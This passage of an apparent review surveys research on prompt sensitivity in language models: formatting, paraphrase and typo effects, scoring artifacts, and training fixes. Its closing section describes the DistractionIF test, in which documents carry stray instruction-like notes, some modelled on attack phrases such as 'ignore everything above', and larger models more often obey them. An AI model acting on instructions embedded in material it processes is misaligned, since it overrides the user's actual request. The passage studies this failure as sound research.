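| Mistral 7B | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.63 |

Tuning generally made these models less sensitive to template changes, but it made all four more sensitive to paraphrases. Its effects were less consistent on multiple-choice questions. The tuned OLMo was much more sensitive to paraphrases than its base version (0.83 against 0.19) but somewhat less sensitive to new templates (1.50 against 1.67).

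The type of prompt change can't explain the whole disagreement, because Qin and colleagues also tested paraphrases of open-ended requests. The measures may explain more of it. The POSIX index uses the logarithm of a probability, so a model's score rises sharply if the model is very confident in one answer under one prompt and equally confident in a different answer under another. The interaction measure scales each model's values first, which removes much of the effect of overall confidence. If tuning makes a model more confident in its own phrasing, its POSIX score could rise even if its answers mean much the same as before.

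### Why equivalent prompts lead to different probabilities

*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* gives a mathematical account of why models respond differently to prompts with the same meaning. At any layer, a model represents the prompt as a list of numbers, h. Two equivalent prompts give lists h₀ and h₁, which differ by Δh. The rest of the model turns each list into a log probability for the next token.

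The gradient says how quickly that log probability changes as each number in the list changes. For a small difference between the lists, multiplying each change by its gradient and adding the results gives a good estimate of the total effect:

change in log probability ≈ gradient · Δh

This is a first-order Taylor expansion, which treats a curved function as straight over a short distance. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then says that such a product can never exceed the product of the two lengths:

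|change in log probability| ≤ length of gradient × length of Δh

The right-hand side is the bound. If either length is close to zero, the two prompts must give nearly the same probability. If both lengths are large, the probabilities may differ, but the change is still zero if Δh lies in a direction that doesn't affect the next token.

The paper measured both lengths in eleven small models. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, the gradient shrank from the early layers to the later ones, but the distance between equivalent prompts grew from near zero to about 70. Their product rose overall, so the bound became looser. In an image classifier, by contrast, pictures of the same class moved closer together through most of the layers. The paper concludes that language models spread equivalent prompts apart instead of clustering them as they should.

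That comparison is weaker than it looks. The paper scaled the image representations to length one before measuring distances, so no two could be more than 2 apart. A distance of 70 must come from unscaled representations, which means part of the growth could reflect larger numbers in later layers. The approximation is also least reliable when the distance is large.

The paper also replaced the model's internal numbers partway through the calculation for one prompt with those from an equivalent prompt. In the 4-billion-parameter Qwen1.5, the average difference in log probability fell from 2.49 to 1.66 when the swap came a quarter of the way through the layers, to 1.06 halfway and to 0.73 at three quarters. This confirms that the internal difference carries through to the output. But later swaps would be expected to produce somewhat larger drops anyway, because they leave fewer layers in which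 the two prompts can differ.

Within each model series, a looser bound went with a higher PromptSensiScore, so the bound seems to track real changes in answers, at least among similar models. PromptSensiScore, a measure from an earlier study called *ProSA*, is the share of prompt pairs for a given question in which one prompt leads to a right answer and the other to a wrong one. With 12 prompts there are 66 pairs, so a question that a model gets right with six of the prompts has 36 mismatched pairs and scores 0.55. A question it gets right with 11 prompts scores 0.17.

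Which half of the prompt was more sensitive to a one-word change varied with model size. The paper replaced one word with a synonym in either the first or second half of a test template, which began by calling the model a very helpful assistant and ended by telling it to reply with only a letter. In the Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 billion and 1.8 billion parameters, a change in the second half moved the internal numbers further. In the 4-billion model, a change in the first half did. The shift was weaker in Llama 3.2, where the second half mattered more at 1 billion parameters and the two halves were about equal at 3 billion.

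Larger models may therefore give more weight to how a prompt begins, which would fit the idea that they infer more from its framing. But the older Pythia models responded more to the second half of the prompt at every size, and GPT-2 showed no consistent trend. The experiment measured internal distances instead of answers, used only a few replacement words and included no model above 4 billion parameters.

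### Models that read images

Qin and colleagues' text models improved steadily, but not every family of models that answer questions about pictures did. Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, created 48 formats by varying the option labels, the punctuation after them and the separators between options. They also rotated the order of the options so that a preference for one position would not distort the results.

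To see whether size helped, they compared two models from each of three families on a test that requires finding small details in high-resolution images.

| Model | Accuracy in worst format | Accuracy in best format | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 72.65% | 81.71% | 9.1 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 78.85% | 81.54% | 2.7 points |
| Gemma-3 4B | 32.31% | 36.25% | 3.9 points |
| Gemma-3 27B | 41.78% | 47.65% | 5.9 points |
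| GPT-5.2-nano | 57.21% | 61.41% | 4.2 points |
| GPT-5.2-mini | 67.61% | 71.81% | 4.2 points |

The paper's text gives the Qwen gaps as 7.1 and 2.6 points, which don't quite match these accuracies, but the direction is the same. The larger Qwen was steadier, the larger Gemma was less steady, and the two GPT models had equal gaps. The smaller Qwen beat the larger one in seven of the 48 formats.

The Gemma result is weak evidence that size increases sensitivity, since it compares only one pair of models on one dataset. The smaller model also got only about a third of the questions right, and this low accuracy may account for some of its apparent steadiness. The result still shows that a larger model in the same family need not have a smaller gap.

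Rosenthal and colleagues traced much of the variation to tokenization, which has little to do with model size. Some tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, turn "(A" into a single token, so the letter "A" never appears alone. The model then has to produce a label that it has not seen in that form. Formats that caused this lowered the score of LLaVA-1.5, an open image model, by an average of 43 points but did not affect Qwen2.5-VL. Gemma-3's tokenizer kept the letter separate in every format, and Gemma-3 varied least in the main comparison of seven models.

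When the researchers prompted the seven models to pick their preferred format from a list of formatting choices, five picked capital letters, a colon and a line break. A sixth picked the same format but with a bracket instead of the colon. These six models' choices had average ranks between 5 and 14 out of 48. A user who sticks to an ordinary layout will therefore often avoid the worst results without knowing anything about tokens.

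### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement arises because researchers asked different questions. Sclar and colleagues showed that sensitivity remains in large models, while Qin and colleagues showed that it falls as models grow. These findings are compatible because sensitivity can fall without disappearing.

The choice of measure can also reverse the result, as it did when Sadrieh trained two Llama and two Qwen3 models on many phrasings of the same tasks and tested them on new tasks. In one version of the test, the models wrote answers that were scored on how closely their words matched a reference answer. In the other, the models only had to give the correct option a higher probability than the alternatives. The table compares models that received the same shuffled mix of phrasings.

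| Measure | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst template, written answers | 31 points | 22 points | 20 points | 28 points |
| Best minus worst template, ranked options | 16 points | 19 points | 11 points | 7 points |
| Variance on single questions, written answers | 0.114 | 0.031 | 0.124 | 0.033 |
| Variance on single questions, ranked options | 0.165 | 0.154 | 0.064 | 0.057 |

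With written answers, the gap between templates shrinks with size for Llama and grows for Qwen. With ranked options, it grows for Llama and shrinks for Qwen. The variance on single questions falls with size in every case, but by nearly three quarters for written answers and only about a tenth for ranked ones. By choosing one row and one family, a researcher could report that larger models are less sensitive to the prompt, more sensitive or about the same.

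The gap between templates can grow even as results on individual questions vary less, because losses on different questions add up only when the same template causes them. Sadrieh found that differences between templates were more consistent across questions in the larger models, especially in Qwen. This consistency could make a large model's failures easier to anticipate, because a user who finds a bad template on some questions can avoid it on others.

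The models in these comparisons also differ in training method as well as size, and Sadrieh suspects that the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model behaved unusually because the training did not include its output layer. Other studies use base models in some comparisons and tuned models in others, although tuning itself can raise or lower sensitivity.

The number of sizes tested also matters. Any two models will almost always show a rise or a fall, which may be due to chance, so the six series in Qin and colleagues' study are stronger evidence than the single Gemma pair or the slight rise in Llama-2-chat. The evidence suggests that larger open models are usually less sensitive to changes that preserve meaning, but the improvement is modest on some measures and some families do not follow the pattern. None of these studies shows sensitivity rising consistently with size across several families.

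### Training a model to ignore the wording

Sadrieh tested whether sensitivity depends only on model size by trying to reduce it through training, without making the models larger. The usual approach is to train a model on several phrasings of each question. For each phrasing, training calculates a gradient, which indicates how to adjust each parameter to make the right answer more likely. It then averages the gradients.

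Different phrasings often push the same parameter in opposite directions during training. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama, at least two phrasings did so for 57% of the parameters, and averaging across phrasings cancelled about a fifth of the gradient's overall size. The conflict was strongest in the early layers, perhaps because these are closest to the surface form of the text.

Sadrieh's method, Prompt-TIES, deals with the conflict in three steps. It discards the smallest 20% of the adjustments from each phrasing. For each parameter, it then adds up the remaining adjustments to find the direction with the larger total. Finally, it averages only the adjustments in that direction. If three phrasings produce adjustments of +0.5, +0.3 and −0.4 to a parameter, the ordinary average is about +0.13, while Prompt-TIES gives +0.4. A variant called Prompt-DARE discards adjustments at random in the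 first step and enlarges the rest to compensate.

The table shows the results on new tasks. Ordinary averaging and Prompt-TIES both put all the phrasings of a question in the same batch, so they differ only in how they combine gradients. Accuracy here means the overlap between the model's answer and the reference.

| Model | Variance, ordinary averaging | Variance, Prompt-TIES | Accuracy, ordinary averaging | Accuracy, Prompt-TIES | Best accuracy from any method |
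|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 0.119 | 0.067 | 50.4% | 50.0% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.111 | 0.056 | 54.7% | 54.1% | 54.8% |
| Llama 8B | 0.034 | 0.026 | 64.0% | 64.3% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.034 | 0.034 | 56.1% | 55.0% | 59.9% |

The method roughly halved the variance on single questions for the two small models. It was slightly less accurate than the most accurate training method on Qwen, and about four points less accurate on Llama. It also needs more memory during training because it keeps a separate gradient for each phrasing.

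The benefit mostly disappeared in the 8-billion-parameter models, although different phrasings conflicted about as much as in the smaller models, at least in Llama, where Sadrieh measured it. But Sadrieh trained only a small set of added parameters in the 8-billion-parameter models, and suggests that adjustments to such parameters can't be combined one by one in the same way. The result therefore doesn't show that this kind of training fails because a model is larger. Nobody has yet trained all the parameters of a large model with the same method, which would settle the question.

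Even where Prompt-TIES worked, it did little to improve scores under the worst templates. The small Llama scored 30% under its worst templates with Prompt-TIES, compared with 38% under a rival training method that had much higher variance on single questions. Sadrieh also examined six questions on which the ordinary small Llama had been especially inconsistent. After Prompt-TIES training, the model gave the same answer under every template on four of them, but one of those four answers was wrong.

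## Tests of frontier models and the effect of how answers are scored

Most of the experiments so far used open models with at most 72 billion parameters, so they don't show whether the strongest commercial models are also sensitive to wording. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) gave altered questions to OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and six open Llama and Qwen models. They concluded that the frontier models are sensitive to wording in much the same way as smaller ones, and that scale alone does not solve the problem.

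### Typos, padding and paraphrases

The researchers, most of them at Meta, changed the questions in six multiple-choice tests in four ways. Word-level changes add typos, drop small words such as "of", or alter the spacing. Padding puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at the start and end of the text. Augmentation adds a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory restatement. Paraphrasing rewords the question.

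GPT-5 checked 2,400 examples of the riskiest word-level changes to see whether the right answer had survived, and found only five that had lost something essential. Some of the changes are still severe. By default, every word has a 50% chance of getting a typo, and few people make that many.

The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost. Each figure is for the most harmful change in its group, so the last column averages four worst cases and overstates the effect of a typical change. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, lost 6.5 points to runs of extra spaces but only 0.2 to spaces around punctuation.

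| Model | Original accuracy | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrase | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5% | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.7% | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
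| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7% | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 | 11.5 |

Size clearly helped in Llama 3.1, where the 70B model's average drop was half that of the 8B model. In Qwen3, the 32B model was steadier than both smaller ones, but the 8B model did worse than the 4B because of quotation marks alone, which lowered its score by 16.5 points. Spaces and line breaks lowered it by at most 1.6. Excluding quotation marks, the average drops would be 3.8 points for the 4B model, 2.9 for the 8B and 3.6 for the 32B, making the 8B model's drop the smallest. For word-level changes and paraphrases, the drop shrinks with each increase in Qwen3's size, but by less than two points in total.

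A larger model can also do much worse under particular conditions. When worked examples came before the question, typos lowered Qwen3 32B's score by 18.3 points, about twice the drop for the two smaller Qwen3 models. The averages also have large uncertainty because they come from only six tests. For word-level changes, the 95% confidence interval runs from 3.2 to 15.6 points for the 32B model and from 5.0 to 17.5 for the 4B.

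The table supports the claim that scale has not removed prompt sensitivity. It doesn't support the claim that scale makes no difference, since the larger model in a family was steadier in most comparisons, as in Qin and colleagues' tests of open models. The rows for Claude and GPT-5 can't be used to judge the effect of scale, because their developers do not publish the models' sizes.

### Dividing the variation between questions and prompts

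A model's results vary partly because some questions are harder than others and partly because the wording changes. Romanou and colleagues separate the two. Let Y be 1 when the model answers correctly and 0 when it does not. Then:

Var(Y) = Var over questions (average of Y over prompts) + Average over questions (Var of Y over prompts)

If p is the share of prompts under which the model gets a question right, the first term is the variance of p across questions, and the second is the average of p × (1 − p). A question the model gets right under every prompt or under none adds nothing to the second term, while one it gets right under half of the prompts adds the most. The paper's brittleness score is the second term divided by the total.

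An invented example shows how to read this score. Each model answers ten questions under many prompts. Model C gets six questions right every time, two wrong every time, and two right half the time. Model D gets nine right every time and one right half the time.

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 70% | 95% |
| Variance due to questions | 0.160 | 0.0225 |
| Variance due to prompts | 0.050 | 0.025 |
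| Brittleness score | 24% | 53% |

D has half as many unstable questions as C but more than twice the brittleness score, because it has almost no consistently hard questions. A high score can therefore mean that a model is unstable or that the test is easy for it.

In the paper, prompts accounted for roughly half of the variance in most of the open models, whatever their size, but a large and a small model with the same share need not change the same number of answers. The two commercial models had less variance overall, and prompts still accounted for more than a quarter of it.

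The researchers ran each prompt only once, so the prompt term also includes chance variation. They therefore treat it as an upper limit on the prompt's effect.

### When the score changes but the answer may not

The scoring software for these tests accepted an answer only if it was inside a particular tag, so a correct answer without the tag was marked wrong. Some results suggest this happened often. With worked examples and quotation marks, Llama 3.1 8B's score fell to 10.7%, about half what random guessing would get on most of the tests, which offer four or five options. GPT-5 scored below Qwen3 4B even on unaltered questions, which a lack of knowledge can't easily explain.

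In a separate analysis of Claude Opus 4.5, Romanou and colleagues left out every question for which their software could not find an answer. Without written reasoning, the model got 92% of the unaltered questions right and lost 2.8 points under three of the most harmful word-level changes. In the main results, it lost 4.3, 4.6 and 6.5 points under the same three changes. The comparison is rough because the two analyses weight the tests differently, but missing or unreadable answers probably account for part of the loss in the main results.

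*Flaw or Artifact?* argues that much of the prompt sensitivity in earlier research came from how answers were scored. The study gave seven models six sets of questions in 12 templates, and scored most of the answers in two ways. For multiple-choice questions, the traditional method counts the option the model assigns the highest probability as its answer, without reading the model's reply. For open questions, a program compares the reply with a reference answer, and "Fifty years" gets only half credit when the reference is "50 years". The other method had a second model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, read the full reply and decide whether it matched the correct answer.

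The scoring method greatly affected results for Gemma-2, a nine-billion-parameter Google model, on a set of school science questions called ARC-Challenge. Under the traditional method, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a model judged the answers instead, the standard deviation was half a point. One likely reason is that some templates asked for a full sentence, such as "I have chosen option" followed by the choice, so the probability that the reply begins with the letter B is a poor guide to which option the model would pick.

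The scoring method also affected how the models ranked. The study measured how closely the ranking of four open models matched from one template to another, on a scale where 1 means an identical order. The average was 0.30 with the traditional method and 0.92 with the judge.

The judge also cut the standard deviation from 14 points to 2 for the older Llama-2 7B chat model, so these gains did not depend on recent improvements in models. A judge was not always necessary, because on a set of mathematics problems the traditional program already recognized equivalent expressions and gave results about as stable as the judge's.

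The flaw in probability scoring also affects larger models. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) tested four open models with 70 to 120 billion parameters in English and Spanish. When it scored each option by its most probable paraphrase instead of its original wording alone, the gap between the two languages narrowed, so part of the gap had come from how the options were phrased.

A model used as a judge is also sensitive to its own prompt. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, reworded the instructions for five judge models and measured how well their verdicts agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Repeating the same instructions gave 0.89. Rewording them gave an average of 0.28 for judging the general quality of open-ended replies and 0.47 for judging correctness against a known answer.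 Agreement on correctness ranged from 0.20 for a Qwen3 model to 0.85 for OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B.

This is a reason to check each judge, but it does not overturn the result for Gemma-2. *Flaw or Artifact?* compared its judge with three human raters and found close agreement, and a second judge model gave nearly the same results on ARC-Challenge. The study can't show whether model size matters, because its four open models all had between seven and nine billion parameters and each came from a different family.

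### Changes that better scoring does not remove

The human ratings in *Flaw or Artifact?* are also evidence against the idea that prompt sensitivity is mostly an illusion. Raters marked one model's answers to 50 questions from each set, under all 12 templates. Average accuracy barely changed between templates, but 27% of the questions were marked right under some templates and wrong under others.

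*What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) found the same pattern in medicine when it tested four models that answer questions about images of tissue. Paraphrasing had no detectable effect on accuracy but changed between 8% and 23% of the answers.

Models look more sensitive to wording when they are scored on the worst of several paraphrases. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) trained a model to write paraphrases that expose factual errors, and tested them on questions that other models had originally answered correctly. On one dataset, GPT-5 failed on about 10% of single paraphrases, but about 25% of questions had at least one paraphrase that led to a wrong answer. Stronger models generally had lower error rates on a single paraphrase. However, testing only questions that a model first answered correctly makes it look less stable than it is, because random variation can then only lower its score.

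Some tasks avoid the scoring problem because a program can check the output exactly. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models for answers of an exact length and counted the words. They worded the same length rule in several ways and ran each prompt three times. The table gives results for 11 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The last instruction in the table comes from a second round, in which the first instruction scored 49.2%.

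| Instruction, for an answer of N words | Answers of the right length |
|---|---|
| Answer using exactly N words | 49.5% |
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words | 50.1% |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words | 39.0% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N | 28.9% |
| Use no word count except N | 18.7% |

Some of these sentences are awkward, but people generally understood them. All five human readers took another version, "Your answer should have no length other than N words", to require exactly N words, yet the models complied with it 12 points less often than with the plain instruction.

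Compliance fell sharply for both strong and weak models. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked first under the plain instruction but fifth under "Use no word count except N", where Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked first. Negative wording can't fully explain the drop, because moving the number to the end of a positive instruction also reduced compliance, from 55% to 37% across nine models.

These results would fit McCoy and colleagues' account that models do worse with rarer text, since people seldom ask for a length in such roundabout ways. But when the researchers asked for data in JSON, a strict format, the "avoid" version worked best, at 21% against 13% for the plain one. Neither rarity nor negation predicts that result, and a user could hardly have foreseen it.

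Typos also seem to cause a genuine loss of accuracy. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put one wrong character into 10% of the words in a prompt. When that character came from a neighbouring key, accuracy fell by 11 to 15 points for four open models with seven to nine billion parameters, 8 points for GPT-4o and 9 points for GPT-5.4. Adding "um" or "you know" had almost no effect, so the prompt's extra length does not explain the loss. A typo breaks a familiar word into unusual tokens, and the model then gives those fragments disproportionate weight.

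The larger model was less affected here too. On a set of mathematics problems, swapping two adjacent letters lowered the four small models' scores by 20 to 28 points, but a 70-billion-parameter model's score by only 13. Damaged numbers caused many of the failures. A typo that turns one digit into another can change the question itself, so some of the wrong answers may have been reasonable.

Models that reasoned longer still lost accuracy when prompts were altered. With its reasoning turned up, GPT-5.4 lost 15 points to mistyped keys instead of 9, although its accuracy on clean prompts was almost the same. The researchers tested it on only 100 questions per set, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Romanou and colleagues found that written reasoning helped Claude Opus 4.5 slightly, reducing its loss from 2.8 to 2.4 points. They also found that altered prompts lowered the quality of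 the reasoning, which may be why it helped so little.

When Romanou and colleagues altered the words in programming tasks, Qwen3 32B's success rate fell from 37% to 1%, and Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 48% to 2%. The models had copied broken spacing from the prompts into their code, such as "numbe r" for "number". Their programs would not run, even if the intended logic was correct.

### Why accurate models look steadier

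High accuracy limits how far a model's scores can spread across wordings, just as it limits the flip rate. Suppose a model averages 98% on a test given in five wordings. Its five scores fall short of 100% by a total of ten points, so even if all the errors came under one wording, it would score 90% there and 100% on the others, a spread of ten points. A model that averages 60% falls short by a total of 200 points, so it could in principle score 0% under one wording and 100% under another.

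This is the ceiling effect, and it complicates comparisons between models of different sizes. Larger models usually score higher, so the spread of their scores across prompts could shrink even if they were no less sensitive to wording.

Gemma-2's answers illustrate how much a test's difficulty affects prompt sensitivity. In the human ratings for *Flaw or Artifact?*, its result was the same under all 12 templates for 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions, where its accuracy was about 90%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, its result was consistent across the same 12 templates for 52% of questions.

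A very large study of wording found the same relation between scores and stability. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, a different group from the one that described prompts as evidence, took 12,000 instructions and had a model rewrite each in ten ways. Another model, Qwen-plus, answered all 132,000 versions, and a third scored the answers from 1 to 100. Across the instructions, the average score followed this line:

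average score = 93.60 − 1.083 × standard deviation

On the fitted line, an instruction whose scores had a standard deviation of 5 would average about 88, and one with a standard deviation of 20 would average about 72. The line accounted for 70% of the variation in average score.

The study calls this a scaling law, but it compares instructions given to one model, not models of different sizes. Some relation of this kind would appear even without a deeper cause. If ten versions of an instruction score 90 and one scores 20, the one failure lowers the average to 84 and raises the standard deviation from 0 to 20. Some of the rewrites added vague conditions or irrelevant background, so not every change in the answers was a mistake.

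Rewriting instructions to use technical terms and name a definite action made the output more consistent in both programming and creative writing, but it raised the average score only in programming. For programming tasks, the standard deviation fell from 13 to 8 and the average score rose from 77 to 83. For creative writing, the standard deviation fell from 9 to 4 and the average score fell from 79 to 73.

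Ceiling effects probably had a limited influence on the comparison of Claude, GPT-5, Qwen3 and Llama. Average accuracy on the unaltered questions was between 43% and 82%, so every model had room to fall. A stronger test of the effect of model size would choose questions for each model so that all models started with the same accuracy, which would mean giving larger models harder questions.

### Models released since mid-2026

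Few tests so far have varied the prompts given to newer models, and most of them measure something other than accuracy on reworded questions. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) studied choices such as whether to move a dog or a watercolour painting out of the rain first. It paraphrased 262 such prompts and found no reliable shift in how often four models put the living subject first. Individual answers could still have changed without shifting that rate, as can also happen with accuracy.

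*Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) measured how much models add unsupported qualifications when they edit a paragraph. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.72 and 0.77 in two runs with the same prompt, and 0.61 with a different one. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.11 with both prompts. Scores differed far more between models than between these prompts, so a user could anticipate this habit without knowing the exact wording of the prompt.

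In July 2026, participants in a training programme on AI safety spent five days checking whether wording affects tests of honesty, persuasion and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They tried 26 variations on 14 models and found no clear relation between a model's general capability and how much its behaviour changed. The one exception was that presenting a request as hypothetical increased sycophancy more in less capable models. That trend came largely from a few weak Llama models, and with so many combinations tested, one could easily stand out by chance. The experiment, whose final round cost about $80, used only seven original prompts and ran each variation four times, so it was too small to rule out an effect of capability in either direction.

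The broadest test of recent models, *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026), covered agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools. The study removed information from the agents' instructions and other inputs, added irrelevant information, or replaced correct details with wrong ones. These changes go well beyond rewording, and an agent should respond to some of them. The study divided each model's drop in score by its original score, because weak models have fewer points to lose and could otherwise look steady.

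All ten models did worse on both sets of tasks. More capable models tended to have smaller drops, and the three most capable, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, dropped less than half as much as the others on average. With ten models and 25 original tasks in each set, the overall relation between capability and the size of the drop was weak enough to be due to chance.

Overall capability also poorly predicted how much of its score an individual model would lose. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash differed by one point on a general index of capability. On professional tasks in banking, consulting and law, Pro lost 4% of its original score and Flash lost 47%. On the other set of tasks, which involved working across everyday software, Pro lost 25% and Flash 24%. For these two models, stability on one kind of work did not predict stability on the other.

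## Experiments with stray instructions, framing and pressure

A comment left in a document, a leading question or an objection from the user might be evidence of what the user wants, whereas a change from a colon to a dash is not. If larger models infer more from a prompt, as the argument about better interpretation predicts, such comments, questions and objections should affect them more than they affect smaller models.

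A model translating a contract should not obey a comment that one lawyer left for another, but if the user asks for the latest terms, it should use a corrected date given in that comment. Any experiment of this kind needs a rule for which details a model should act on, and some of the rules below are disputable.

### Notes addressed to someone else

In *The Curse of Helpfulness*, Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a case in which larger models did clearly worse. Their test, DistractionIF, copies a common office task. A user supplies a document and asks for one thing, but the document contains leftover remarks that resemble instructions.

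In one example, the user asks the model to extract the names, places, times and events from a report about a server failure. Comments between colleagues follow the report. One colleague wants lines of at most 15 characters for a mobile screen, another wants any Python code to follow a style guide, and a manager wants the key points of a weekly summary as a numbered list. None of this concerns the user's request, so the model should only extract the facts.

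Each test item combines one of 13 tasks, such as translating, polishing or making a table, with three distractions from a pool of more than 40. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the documents, with a correct answer and a five-point checklist for each. One point covers the task, three cover the distractions and one covers the format. A model passes only if it satisfies all five. GPT-4o marked the responses. The researchers corrected the checklists by hand and audited 200 verdicts for each of several models.

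The researchers presented the same content in three arrangements. In the first, the task and the document are in one message. In the second, the document comes in one message and the task in a later one. In the third, the task is in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, and the user's message contains only the document.

With written reasoning switched off, the average pass rate in the Qwen3 family fell from 66% for the model with 0.6 billion parameters to 38% for the one with 235 billion, and it fell in all three arrangements. This is inverse scaling, in which larger models do worse than smaller ones. Su and colleagues note that an earlier competition, the Inverse Scaling Prize, collected other such tasks, and that some of those trends reversed at still larger sizes.

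They suggest that larger models over-interpret the document. A small model processes the stray notes in the same way as the rest of the text. A larger one distinguishes the real content from the notes about how to present it, and then acts on those notes. This is close to what the argument predicts, since the notes do carry information and the larger model uses more of it.

It also means that a small model can pass the test only because it fails to recognize a remark as a request. Its consistency then resembles that of a weak model that always gives the same wrong answer.

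Some features of the test may exaggerate the problem. A model that numbers its lists out of habit fails the check for numbered lists, even if the manager's comment had no effect on it. Some of the distractions, such as requests to ignore everything above and false claims of top priority, are standard in deliberate attacks, although the test rewrites them as casual remarks. In real work, a user who forwards an email asking for a numbered list might also want one.

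Architecture may also contribute to the drop in scores. The 235-billion-parameter model uses a mixture-of-experts design, which Qin and colleagues found generally more sensitive to prompt templates, while the smallest Qwen3 models are dense. But architecture can't explain the whole drop, because scores in the single-message arrangement also declined across the dense models up to 32 billion parameters.

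Written reasoning lowered the pass rate of the dense models, which have up to about 32 billion parameters, perhaps because thinking about the document drew more attention to the notes. But it raised the pass rate of all three mixture-of-experts models. Su and colleagues attribute this benefit to large size combined with the architecture, though they acknowledge that they could not separate the two, because the family has no dense models as large as its biggest mixture-of-experts ones. Size is an unlikely cause, because the smallest mixture-of-experts model has 30 billion parameters, no more than the biggest dense model, and uses only three billion for each token.

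Proprietary models such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro generally did better than the open ones, though none ignored the notes reliably. More capable models therefore don't necessarily obey stray notes more often. The proprietary models' developers don't publish parameter counts, so the comparison can't show whether size helped or hurt them.

### Whether larger models lose the distinction

To find out why the larger Qwen3 models did worse, Su and colleagues measured how natural the models found good and bad answers. They used perplexity, which summarizes how surprising a text is to a model:

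perplexity = exp(−average log probability of each token)

A perplexity of 4 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity means that the model predicted the text better.

The researchers took 131 documents on which the 235-billion-parameter model had failed every point on the checklist. They then had six smaller Qwen3 models score two existing answers to each document, the correct one from Gemini 3 Pro and the failed one from the 235-billion-parameter model. Their "robustness margin ratio" is the perplexity of the failed answer divided by that of the correct one. A high ratio means that the failed answer is much less likely under the model being tested.

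| Model | Perplexity of correct answer | Perplexity of distracted answer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 5.33 | 11.96 | 2.24 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 5.98 | 15.27 | 2.55 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.85 | 8.77 | 1.81 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.00 | 5.80 | 1.45 |
| Qwen3 14B | 3.37 | 4.46 | 1.32 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.85 | 3.69 | 1.30 |

The ratio rises between the two smallest models, then falls as the models grow. Su and colleagues conclude that doing the task and following the distraction become less distinct with scale.

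This conclusion is less secure because all the distracted answers came from a Qwen3 model, while all the correct ones came from Gemini. Models in one family share much of their training, and the larger ones probably write more like the largest one. The 32-billion-parameter model may have assigned high probability to the distracted answers because of their phrasing, whether or not it tended to follow the notes. A fairer test would have the same model write both answers, so that they differed only in whether they followed the distraction.

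The ratio would also shrink because better language models predict most text better, which brings both perplexities, and therefore their ratio, closer to 1. The logarithm of the smallest model's perplexity was 1.48 times as large for the distracted answers as for the correct ones. If that proportion had stayed the same, the 32-billion-parameter model would have had a ratio of about 1.66. By this rough calculation, more than half of the fall from 2.24 to 1.30 could come from general improvement in prediction.

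The ratio also doesn't show what a model would write. On average, every model still assigned lower perplexity to the correct answers than to the distracted ones, including the larger models that failed more often. The models' own answers had average perplexities of 1.5 to 1.8, so both ready-made answers were far from what any of the models would have produced.

### Training a model to leave the notes alone

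Su and colleagues then trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to resist distractions. They generated 2,000 new documents in the single-message arrangement and used a form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimization. In this method, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer's reward is the share of checklist points it satisfies. Training then makes the answers that score above the group's average more probable.

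| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Task and document in one message | 54.0% | 66.0% |
| Document first, task later | 63.4% | 66.3% |
| Task in the system prompt | 60.0% | 75.5% |
| IFEval (following explicit instructions) | 82.1% | 83.0% |
| IFBench (following explicit instructions) | 28.6% | 29.3% |

The biggest gain came in an arrangement that the training had not included. Averaged over the three arrangements, the pass rate rose from 59% to 69%. A modest amount of training was therefore enough for the model to overtake the 0.6-billion-parameter model, which is one-thirteenth its size and had a pass rate of 66%.

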